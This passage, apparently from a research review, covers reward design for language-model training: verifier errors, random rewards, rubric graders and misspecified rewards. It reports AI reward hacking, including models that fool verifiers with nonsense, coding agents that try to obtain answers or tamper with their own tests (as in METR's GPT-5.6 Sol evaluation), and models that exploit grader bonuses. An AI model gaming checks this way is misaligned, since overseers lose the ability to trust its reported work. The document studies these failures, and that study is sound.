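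A wrongly rejected answer does limited harm, because the model loses a chance to learn but is not rewarded for a mistake. The model may also learn to write answers in a form the verifier accepts. In one controlled experiment, a model started answering in Chinese because the verifier rejected answers in English.

Huang and colleagues used a small language model to check every answer the rules had rejected, and recovered some of the correct ones. This raised the trained model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter.

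### Wrong answers marked right

Model-based verifiers understand more ways of writing an answer, but they also tend to accept more wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Gupta and Joshi report these error rates from one study:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

This is not true of every model-based verifier. Another in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

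If a verifier rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct answers and accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong answer earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

For the verifiers in the table, J is 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. If the errors are random, the theory predicts that the model being trained learns more slowly when J is smaller, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

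Models can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500; it reached 75.9% when every reward was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the reward on only 30% of the questions, so the formula does not predict every model's behaviour.

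A verifier error that the model can learn to trigger is much more dangerous than a random one. Huang and colleagues trained a small verifier, which became better at judging a fixed set of answers. When they used it to reward a model during reinforcement learning, its rewards rose sharply after about 450 rounds, and GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of nonsense, which the verifier often accepted.

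Gupta and Joshi describe an even clearer case, in which researchers deliberately built a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular word. After training with this verifier, the model's accuracy on simple arithmetic was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A verifier's error rate on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Whether the model can find an error and repeat it matters more.

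Rule-based verifiers can have repeatable errors too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports on one that accepted answers within a fixed percentage of the correct one. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards, where a difference of one is 0.01% or less. This flaw seems unlikely to ruin training, because a model still has to solve nearly all of the problem to get that close.

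### Random rewards that raised scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that some models improved at maths even when the reward was unrelated to the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they did little for a Llama model and eventually made it worse.

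A random reward can change a model under GRPO because some answers in each group score higher than others by luck. These changes should roughly cancel out over many questions, but they didn't, and researchers have proposed several reasons why.

One possible explanation is clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, so clipping can stop it from falling but not from rising. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often. For Qwen2.5-Math, that would include solving problems in the style of computer code, which works well for it.

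*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It finds that clipping changes how varied the model's output is but provides no useful information about which answers are better. Gupta and Joshi also note that later work found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newly made benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may have helped the model recall memorised answers.

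Memorisation probably does not explain every improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, which the model showed no sign of having memorised. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it may just have learned to present its answers in the expected format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested what the prompt contributes by giving the model OLMo-2 random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper argues that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour if the model already has the ability and the prompt brings it out.

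The cause is unsettled, but a higher score does not prove that the model learned from its reward, as with the constant reward in translation. Testing several kinds of model on new problems, with a random reward for comparison, would give stronger evidence. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. These include the experiment with 40% of rewards reversed. However, the same model learned nothing when half were reversed, so random rewards alone cannot explain its progress at 40%.

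R1-Zero's result on the later olympiad is hard to explain as memorisation. The training may still have brought out abilities the base model already had, and DeepSeek argues that base models have much unused potential for reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes correctly gets 1/4. A verifier that checks only the final answer would give this solution the same reward as a valid one, and GRPO would make every step in it more likely. Crossing out digits fails on most other fractions, so a large and varied set of questions should discourage it, but some shortcuts work more often and would be harder to discourage this way.

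Guessing is one of them. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. A model guessing at random would get two to four of its 16 answers to each question right on average, and those answers would earn a positive advantage. This luck acts mostly as noise, because it doesn't consistently favor any particular line of reasoning.

A more serious case comes from a logic benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's survey. The task was to find a general rule that explained a set of examples, but the verifier checked only whether the model labelled the examples correctly. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the individual examples instead of finding a rule. One model did this on as many as 74% of the hard tasks.

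One possible solution is to grade each step of the reasoning, but this usually requires a learned reward. When researchers trained a model against one such grader, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after they rephrased the model's responses, because the grader had partly been rewarding the wording. In another study, using a step-by-step grader as the main reward reduced a small model's accuracy on school maths problems from 71% to 31%.

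Mathematical proofs are even harder to check, because there is often no final answer to compare. DeepSeek left them out of R1's training for this reason. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, which is far stricter than matching an answer. However, Lean does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If someone mistranslates a problem into a claim about all numbers that are both greater than five and less than three, the claim is true because no such numbers exist.

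Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that found empty statements of this kind and statements that were impossible to prove. Proof checking still rules out many errors, but people or models have to get the translation right first.

### What tests leave out

Tests check a program only on particular inputs. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, and none of the test lists contains the same number twice. A program that deletes duplicates while sorting would pass every test but lose data when someone used it on a list with repeated numbers.

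The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When researchers wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, extra tests rejected 15.3% of the programs that had passed the original ones. But only about half of the rejected programs the researchers inspected were actually wrong, so the extra tests also contained mistakes.

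Weak tests don't always lead to reward hacking. Training on the original MBPP tests inflated the reward by about eight points, but accuracy on separate problems stayed the same, and the number of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The model probably couldn't easily distinguish weak tests from strong ones.

Larger projects give a model more opportunities to pass the tests without meeting the specification. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands) a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features the way a user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code.

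*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking. That is probably too broad, because an honest programmer can also build features that work separately and fail together. Whatever causes the gap, the visible tests would be a misleading reward for large programs.

### Passing without doing the task

Some coding agents try to obtain the answer instead of working it out, which is more clearly dishonest than overlooking an untested case. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks and found that nearly every model sometimes did this. The attempts failed because the test environment contained no answers to find, and they were most common on the hardest tasks.

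This behaviour has also made it harder to measure what models can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

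METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
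| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR concluded partly from other benchmark scores that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

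A training program that cannot detect cheating rewards every cheat as a success, so it uses the last method in the table. Gui suggests that models learned the behaviour this way, in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. This is plausible, but Gui studied finished models, not their training.

Training experiments suggest that cheating is common but not inevitable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which eight models could interfere with their own tests during training, but only two learned to do so. In a related experiment, six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of them then began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. In a separate audit of 13 leading models, the rate at which they exploited automatic graders ranged from 0% to 22.3%, so a model can be highly capable without cheating often.

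### How far better checks can go

Developers can reasonably reply that these are fixable faults in particular tests and verifiers. Some fixes have worked well. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, making the graders for a set of agent tasks harder to exploit cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without lowering the success rate. An automatic process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60.

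Huang and colleagues also found that a model-based verifier that gave its verdict directly, without first writing out its reasoning, was much harder to fool. Its rewards stayed very close to GPT-4o's assessments throughout training. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

Other repairs created new problems or only partly worked. When language models wrote new tests to replace weak ones, 61.9% of the tests rejected even the correct solution. In another project, researchers retrained a verifier on the tricks that had fooled it. This prevented the earlier collapses, but a fresh search found new tricks that fooled the verifier between 9% and 31% of the time.

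A more accurate verifier may also improve the trained model only slightly. One verifier was far better than a standard rule-based checker at judging answers, but it improved the final result by 0.8 points. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models.

The reply is strongest for problems with a short, definite answer, where developers can write one verifier and use it for thousands of questions. Large programs each need their own tests, and the *SpecBench* results suggest that the tests miss more as the program grows. Some requirements, such as code that other programmers can easily understand, are hard to test, so developers who want to reward them need another method, such as graded criteria.

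## Open-ended answers: written rubrics graded by a model

Most questions people ask a chat assistant have no short answer that a program can check. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested how well simple formulas could serve as rewards for such questions. They trained a model on a reward built from easily measured features of an answer, then checked whether the model's answers also scored higher on a learned reward not used in the training. They called this reverse reward engineering.

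### Rebuilding a learned reward from simple features

Kim and Seo added four features, one at a time:

- **Length:** the number of words divided by 100.
- **Repetition:** the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number of three-word sequences, which equals 1 if none repeats.
- **Relevance:** how close the answer is in meaning to the question, according to a network that turns texts into lists of numbers.
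- **Question type:** open-ended questions keep the first three features. For questions with one right answer, such as how many films are in a series, the reward ignores length and measures closeness to a reference answer instead.

The reward multiplies the features together, so repetition can cancel out the gain from length. At equal relevance, a 300-word answer in which only a third of the sequences are distinct scores 3 × ⅓ = 1, the same as a 100-word answer with no repetition.

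The target was StarlingRM-34B, a large reward model. The researchers trained a language model on each version of the formula for up to 5,000 steps and scored its answers to 805 prompts every 500 steps. The table shows the rank correlation between the formula's and the target's scores during training. A value of 1 means they always rose together.

| Formula | Anthropic-HH dataset | AlpacaFarm dataset |
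|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All three, plus question type | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When the reward was based on length alone, the target score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. An earlier study had found that a length reward worked well, but its training stopped after 400 steps. A reward based on relevance alone also failed.

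With GPT-4 as the judge, the full formula raised the model's win rate on a standard set of prompts from 15.9% to 23.4%. Training directly on StarlingRM-34B raised it to 29.1%, but the formula did less damage to other abilities. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the model's score on unrelated language tasks stayed at 34.9 with the formula but fell to 17.3 with StarlingRM-34B.

No person judged any of these answers, so the study shows only that a formula can approximate one model's judgments. Besides readable features, the formula also needed reference answers and GPT-4 to sort the questions by type. It doesn't check whether an answer to an open-ended question is true, so a long, varied and relevant answer full of errors would score as well as a correct one.

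### Criteria in words

A rubric replaces the formula's features with sentences. People, or a language model, write a list of criteria, and a second language model, the grader, decides whether an answer meets each one. The usual score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn at home, and the rubric has four criteria:

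| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to cover it with a clean, non-stick dressing | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions a suitable painkiller | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 2.7/2.7 = 1.00 | 2.4/2.7 = 0.89 |

Answer A also recommends spreading butter on the burn, which traps heat and can lead to infection. Answer B is clearly better, but no criterion covers harmful advice, so even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would score A higher. Training would then make all of answer A more likely, including the advice to use butter.

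The developers could add a criterion against recommending butter, but it would not catch an answer that recommends toothpaste. A criterion that the answer "contains no harmful advice" would cover both only if the grader knew that both are harmful. With a rubric, people can name qualities that no formula measures, such as whether an essay's argument supports its conclusion, but the score then depends on a model's judgement and includes that model's errors, as a learned reward does.

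### OpenAI's rules for refusals

Rubrics are promising for safety behaviour because companies already write detailed policies about it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system OpenAI built because human comparisons were slow to update and sometimes trained the model toward the wrong behaviour. For example, some labellers preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

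The researchers wrote short statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains an apology or that it criticises the user. The grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the program adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The researchers used a program to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. First, a language model wrote four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For requests that should be refused, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response containing the forbidden content. The program then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each response scored at least one point higher than every worse one. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People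 labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

They compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained on additional human safety comparisons. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The last column is the F1 score, which is high only if both other figures are high.

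| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules clearly gave a better balance than the human comparisons. Their small advantage over training for helpfulness alone could be due to chance, but another test showed a larger difference. On 790 unsafe requests from a public dataset, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, labeled 95% of the responses safe after training with the rules and 86% after training for helpfulness alone.

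The human comparisons caused a worse problem at first. An early model trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because too few comparisons showed a refusal losing to a helpful answer. The researchers had to add more examples of bad refusals before they could use the data as a baseline. The written rules penalize every needless refusal the model produces.

However, the grader has to be capable. The largest one judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, but the smallest did so only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Mu and colleagues also doubted that rules would work as well for subjective tasks such as writing an essay. They suggested using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human comparisons for qualities such as coherence.

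### A separate rubric for every question

OpenAI's rules applied to broad types of request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. A language model wrote each rubric from a reference answer and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria.

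The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO. They sampled 16 answers to each question and graded them with GPT-4o-mini. They tried the weighted sum, but got better results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

In one experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 other conversations from it:

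| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating by the grader | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

In the paper's results, a reference answer without a rubric added about eight points over a plain overall rating, as did a rubric written without a reference answer. A rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. The paper concludes that even its weakest rubrics significantly outperformed the rating with a reference answer, but their lead of 0.3 points is too small to support this.

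These scores may also overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench uses rubrics and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and evaluation. Their multiple-choice test, GPQA-Diamond, is more independent. On its difficult science questions, rubric training raised accuracy by up to 7% relative to training on overall ratings.

Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models write poor pitfalls because they have to guess what mistakes another model will make.

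Rubrics can also supplement the answer checkers used in mathematics. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also reports a project in which training on rubric and answer-checker rewards together worked better than training on either alone.

### Graders that give credit too easily

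Some graders accept text that contains no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten such responses on several models. GPT-4o accepted a response containing only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Two large open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, accepted the words "Thought process:" 60% to 90% of the time. The researchers also trained graders that resisted these tricks much better, so this weakness is at least partly fixable.

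Subtler errors matter more in training because a model can raise its score by repeating them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happened. They trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader. Every 25 steps, they looked for criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and asked three leading models from different companies whether the answer met them.

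When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, the share showed no rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science ones, judged by the majority view of the same three models. Training therefore concentrated the trained model's apparent progress on the criteria that the grader judged badly.

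The mistakes were mostly ordinary misreadings, which the burn rubric can illustrate:

- **Partial credit (36%):** the answer says to cover the burn but not with what, and the grader accepts it.
- **Reading between the lines (35%):** the answer never says when to see a doctor, but the grader decides that it implied this.
- **Loose matching (29%):** the answer discusses pain in general, and the grader counts this as mentioning a painkiller.

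The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

HealthBench scores confirmed that the weaker grader did some harm. They peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not show that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. That likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three reference models scored the answers highest.

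In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to the reward. An additional grader added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. After training with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus and 31.7 before training. Its HealthBench scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8, respectively.

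The model found a bonus sooner if good answers already tended to have the feature it rewarded. In the instruction-following runs, the model found the bonus for particular words at about step 116 and the one for self-praise at about step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because training on genuine quality also makes the features that accompany it more common.

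Scoring with a different judge did not always reveal the damage. On ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ArenaHard judge favored the same habits.

### Better scores, worse answers

A better grader cannot fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger grader, then had their three reference models compare its answers to medical questions with the original model's. When these models judged with the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

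On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics probably encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its results on the criteria for correctness and omission fell slightly. The researchers did not retrain with a different balance of criteria, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

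No people compared the answers either, and the judges without rubrics could be wrong. But language model judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is more convincing. The result also casts doubt on HealthBench as a test of rubric training. The trained model's HealthBench score kept rising to the end, and about three quarters of the weight in that benchmark's rubrics is also for including something in the answer. The gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported on HealthBench could therefore hide a similar decline.

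### Changing the rubric

Varying a rubric during training can make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, which could discourage a model from relying on a few criteria that the grader judges badly. The method does not add missing criteria, so it would not stop the advice about butter.

*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. However, some faults appear only once a model has started to optimise its score, a limitation Gunjal and colleagues also met with their pitfalls.

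Other researchers revise the rubrics during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that compare pairs of the model's answers and use the differences to write new criteria. If the model began recommending butter, comparing that answer with one that did not could lead to a new criterion against it, but only if the person or model comparing them could identify butter as bad for burns.

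## Why pushing a score up separates it from what it stands for

The burn rubric gave full marks to an answer that recommended butter because none of its criteria covered harmful advice. A reward can also include every quality people care about and still fail, if it weights them badly or measures them in a way that works only for ordinary outputs. These errors may do little harm while the score is only used to measure what a model already produces. They matter much more once training optimizes for high scores, because it tends to find outputs that score higher than they should.

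### Mistakes in writing the reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine faulty rewards in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They sorted the faults into three kinds:

- **Wrong weights:** the reward covers the right qualities but counts some of them too much or too little. A traffic reward might penalise harsh acceleration too lightly.
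- **Wrong measure:** the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea. A city that wants short commutes might reward high average speed.
- **Wrong scope:** the reward measures the right thing in too few places. If a city monitors only its highways, congestion can move to local streets without affecting the score.

Generative models have had all three problems. The molecule reward in *Sequence Tutor* gave drug-likeness too little weight, ROUGE measures shared words in place of summary quality, and the visible tests in *SpecBench* checked each feature only in isolation. Leaving out a quality is the same as giving it zero weight, but Pan and colleagues classed their example, an epidemic reward that ignored the political damage from restrictions, as a wrong measure.

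The speed reward shows how a fault can stay hidden until networks get larger. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. Small networks trained on this reward learned to merge their cars onto a highway by slightly slowing the cars already there. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were more numerous, never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but made the average commute longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

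In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse by the true measure, and in four of those the drop was sudden. Performance dropped in one of the four cases with wrong weights and in four of the five cases with other faults. This doesn't show that wrong weights are generally safer, because the researchers chose how large each mistake was. A faulty reward can also work well. In the video game, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and also earned more game points. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.

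Designers can also be wrong about the system they are training. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes faulty rewards partly to false beliefs about the agent and partly to people's limited ability to predict what a reward will lead to. For example, a designer who assumes that a car will always try to merge has no reason to write a rule against parking on the ramp.

### Tuning a reward until it works

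A reward that matches the true goal exactly, such as 1 point for success and 0 for anything else, is often too sparse to learn from. Experts usually replace it with a reward that gives more frequent feedback. They develop this reward by trial and error, training a system on it, looking at the results and adjusting it.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed in computer experiments that designing a reward by trial and error can overfit it to one learning algorithm and its settings. They found signs of the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards. The melody weights that failed on Bach's chorales may be a partial example, although the music had changed as well as the network.

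Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each action separately, whereas reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over many steps. Suppose a melody rule gives one point for every note in the key, which seems sensible for any single note. A bar of sixteen fast notes then earns 16 points and a bar of four slow ones earns 4, so the rule mostly rewards speed.

Programs can now do some of this trial and error. In the Eureka system, a language model writes reward code, trains a simulated robot with it, and revises the code using numerical results. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave Eureka a task in which a humanoid robot had to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target. The trained robot threw the package instead. The benchmark counted a thrown package as delivered, so Eureka could not detect the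 problem from its numerical results.

Lee and colleagues instead had GPT-5 spend five rounds watching videos of the robot, scoring each part of the task and revising the reward code. Their robots succeeded about as often as Eureka's on the humanoid tasks and followed the instructions more closely. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored how well the robots followed instructions, so it may miss some of the same errors as GPT-5.

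### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a system should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it. This evidence is strong only for the kinds of situation the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses as its main example a robot whose designer expects it to cross grass and dirt. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and never thinks about lava. If the robot meets lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive in.

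The method assumes that designers usually write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind. If w is the written reward and v is the true one, then

P(w | v) ∝ e^(k · V(w))

where V(w) is the average true reward from the behaviour that w produces in that setting, and k measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around, so P(v | w) is proportional to P(w | v) · P(v), where P(v) is the probability of v before the program sees what the designer wrote.

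Suppose the program starts by treating lava as equally likely to be harmless or disastrous. The designer's map contained no lava, so she would have written the same reward in either case, and the odds remain equal. If a shortcut across lava gains 1 point if lava is harmless and loses 10 if it is disastrous, its average value is −4.5, so the robot should go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot even more cautious by having it plan to avoid risk.

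The same reasoning applies when two signals always agreed in the designer's setting but later disagree. In another test, some squares looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to another. The literal robot went to those squares because its reward relied on one sensor, while the cautious robot chose a target that both sensors agreed on. The length bias of reward models is a similar problem.

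According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method requires knowing which other rewards the designer could have written and how the system would have behaved under each. That is manageable on a small grid map. For a text generator, the designer's setting would be the set of outputs she had in mind, and nobody records that. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier. She writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them as separate pieces of evidence.

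### The best model for a given score

Even a small mistake in the reward can dominate the result of training, and the reason is visible in the formula for the best possible model, which DPO also relies on. If p(x) is the reference model's probability of writing an output x and r(x) is the score, the model that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty is

π\*(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

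To see why, solve this formula for r(x), as DPO does, and substitute the result into the objective. For any model π, p(x) cancels and the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the KL divergence depends on π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other model can do better.

The score appears in an exponent, so each extra point multiplies an output's odds by e^(1/β). That is a factor of 1.6 when β is 2, and 7.4 when β is 0.5.

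Suppose a model can write only three outputs, A, B and C. The score is exactly right for A and B but badly wrong for C, which the reference model writes once in a thousand attempts.

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 8 | −1 |

The formula gives these results:

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
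|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| β = 2 | 69.6% | 28.1% | 2.3% | 1.86 | 1.65 |
| β = 1 | 52.2% | 12.8% | 35.1% | 3.98 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.03% | 99.6% | 7.98 | −0.99 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. As β falls further, C takes over. The reference model is 600 times as likely to produce A as C, but C's score is six points higher, which cancels this advantage once β drops to about 0.94. The mean true value peaks at about 1.66, when β is roughly 2.5. The proxy score keeps rising as β falls below that point, so it can't be used to tell when to stop training.

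*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect by splitting the reward into a true part q and a spurious part s:

r(x) = α · q(x) + (1 − α) · s(x)

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the best model multiplies each output's probability by one factor for its real quality and another for its spurious features. The spurious factor can outweigh the real one if bad outputs have more of the spurious features. In the paper's two-output example, training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked accurate on the training data.

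*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a range of states between 0 and 1, in which the state with the highest proxy value is the worst by human standards. Under the same kind of exponential weighting, probability shifts among the states while optimisation is weak, but almost all of it gathers at the worst state as optimisation gets stronger.

### When the score leaves out a quality

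The three-output example contains an obvious mistake. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) showed that a score can fail even when it correctly measures everything it includes, because those qualities compete for limited resources with the ones it leaves out.

They describe the state of the world by L qualities, s₁ to s_L, that people care about. The true utility U(s) rises with each quality. C(s) also rises with each quality, and the resource limit C(s) ≤ 0 prevents them all from rising indefinitely. The proxy depends on only some of the qualities.

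One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the resource limit caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the four qualities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system raises revenue and engagement equally:

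| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early optimisation benefits everyone. Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy score reduces total utility by 1.86 points, because the system gets them by giving up what remains of diversity and well-being.

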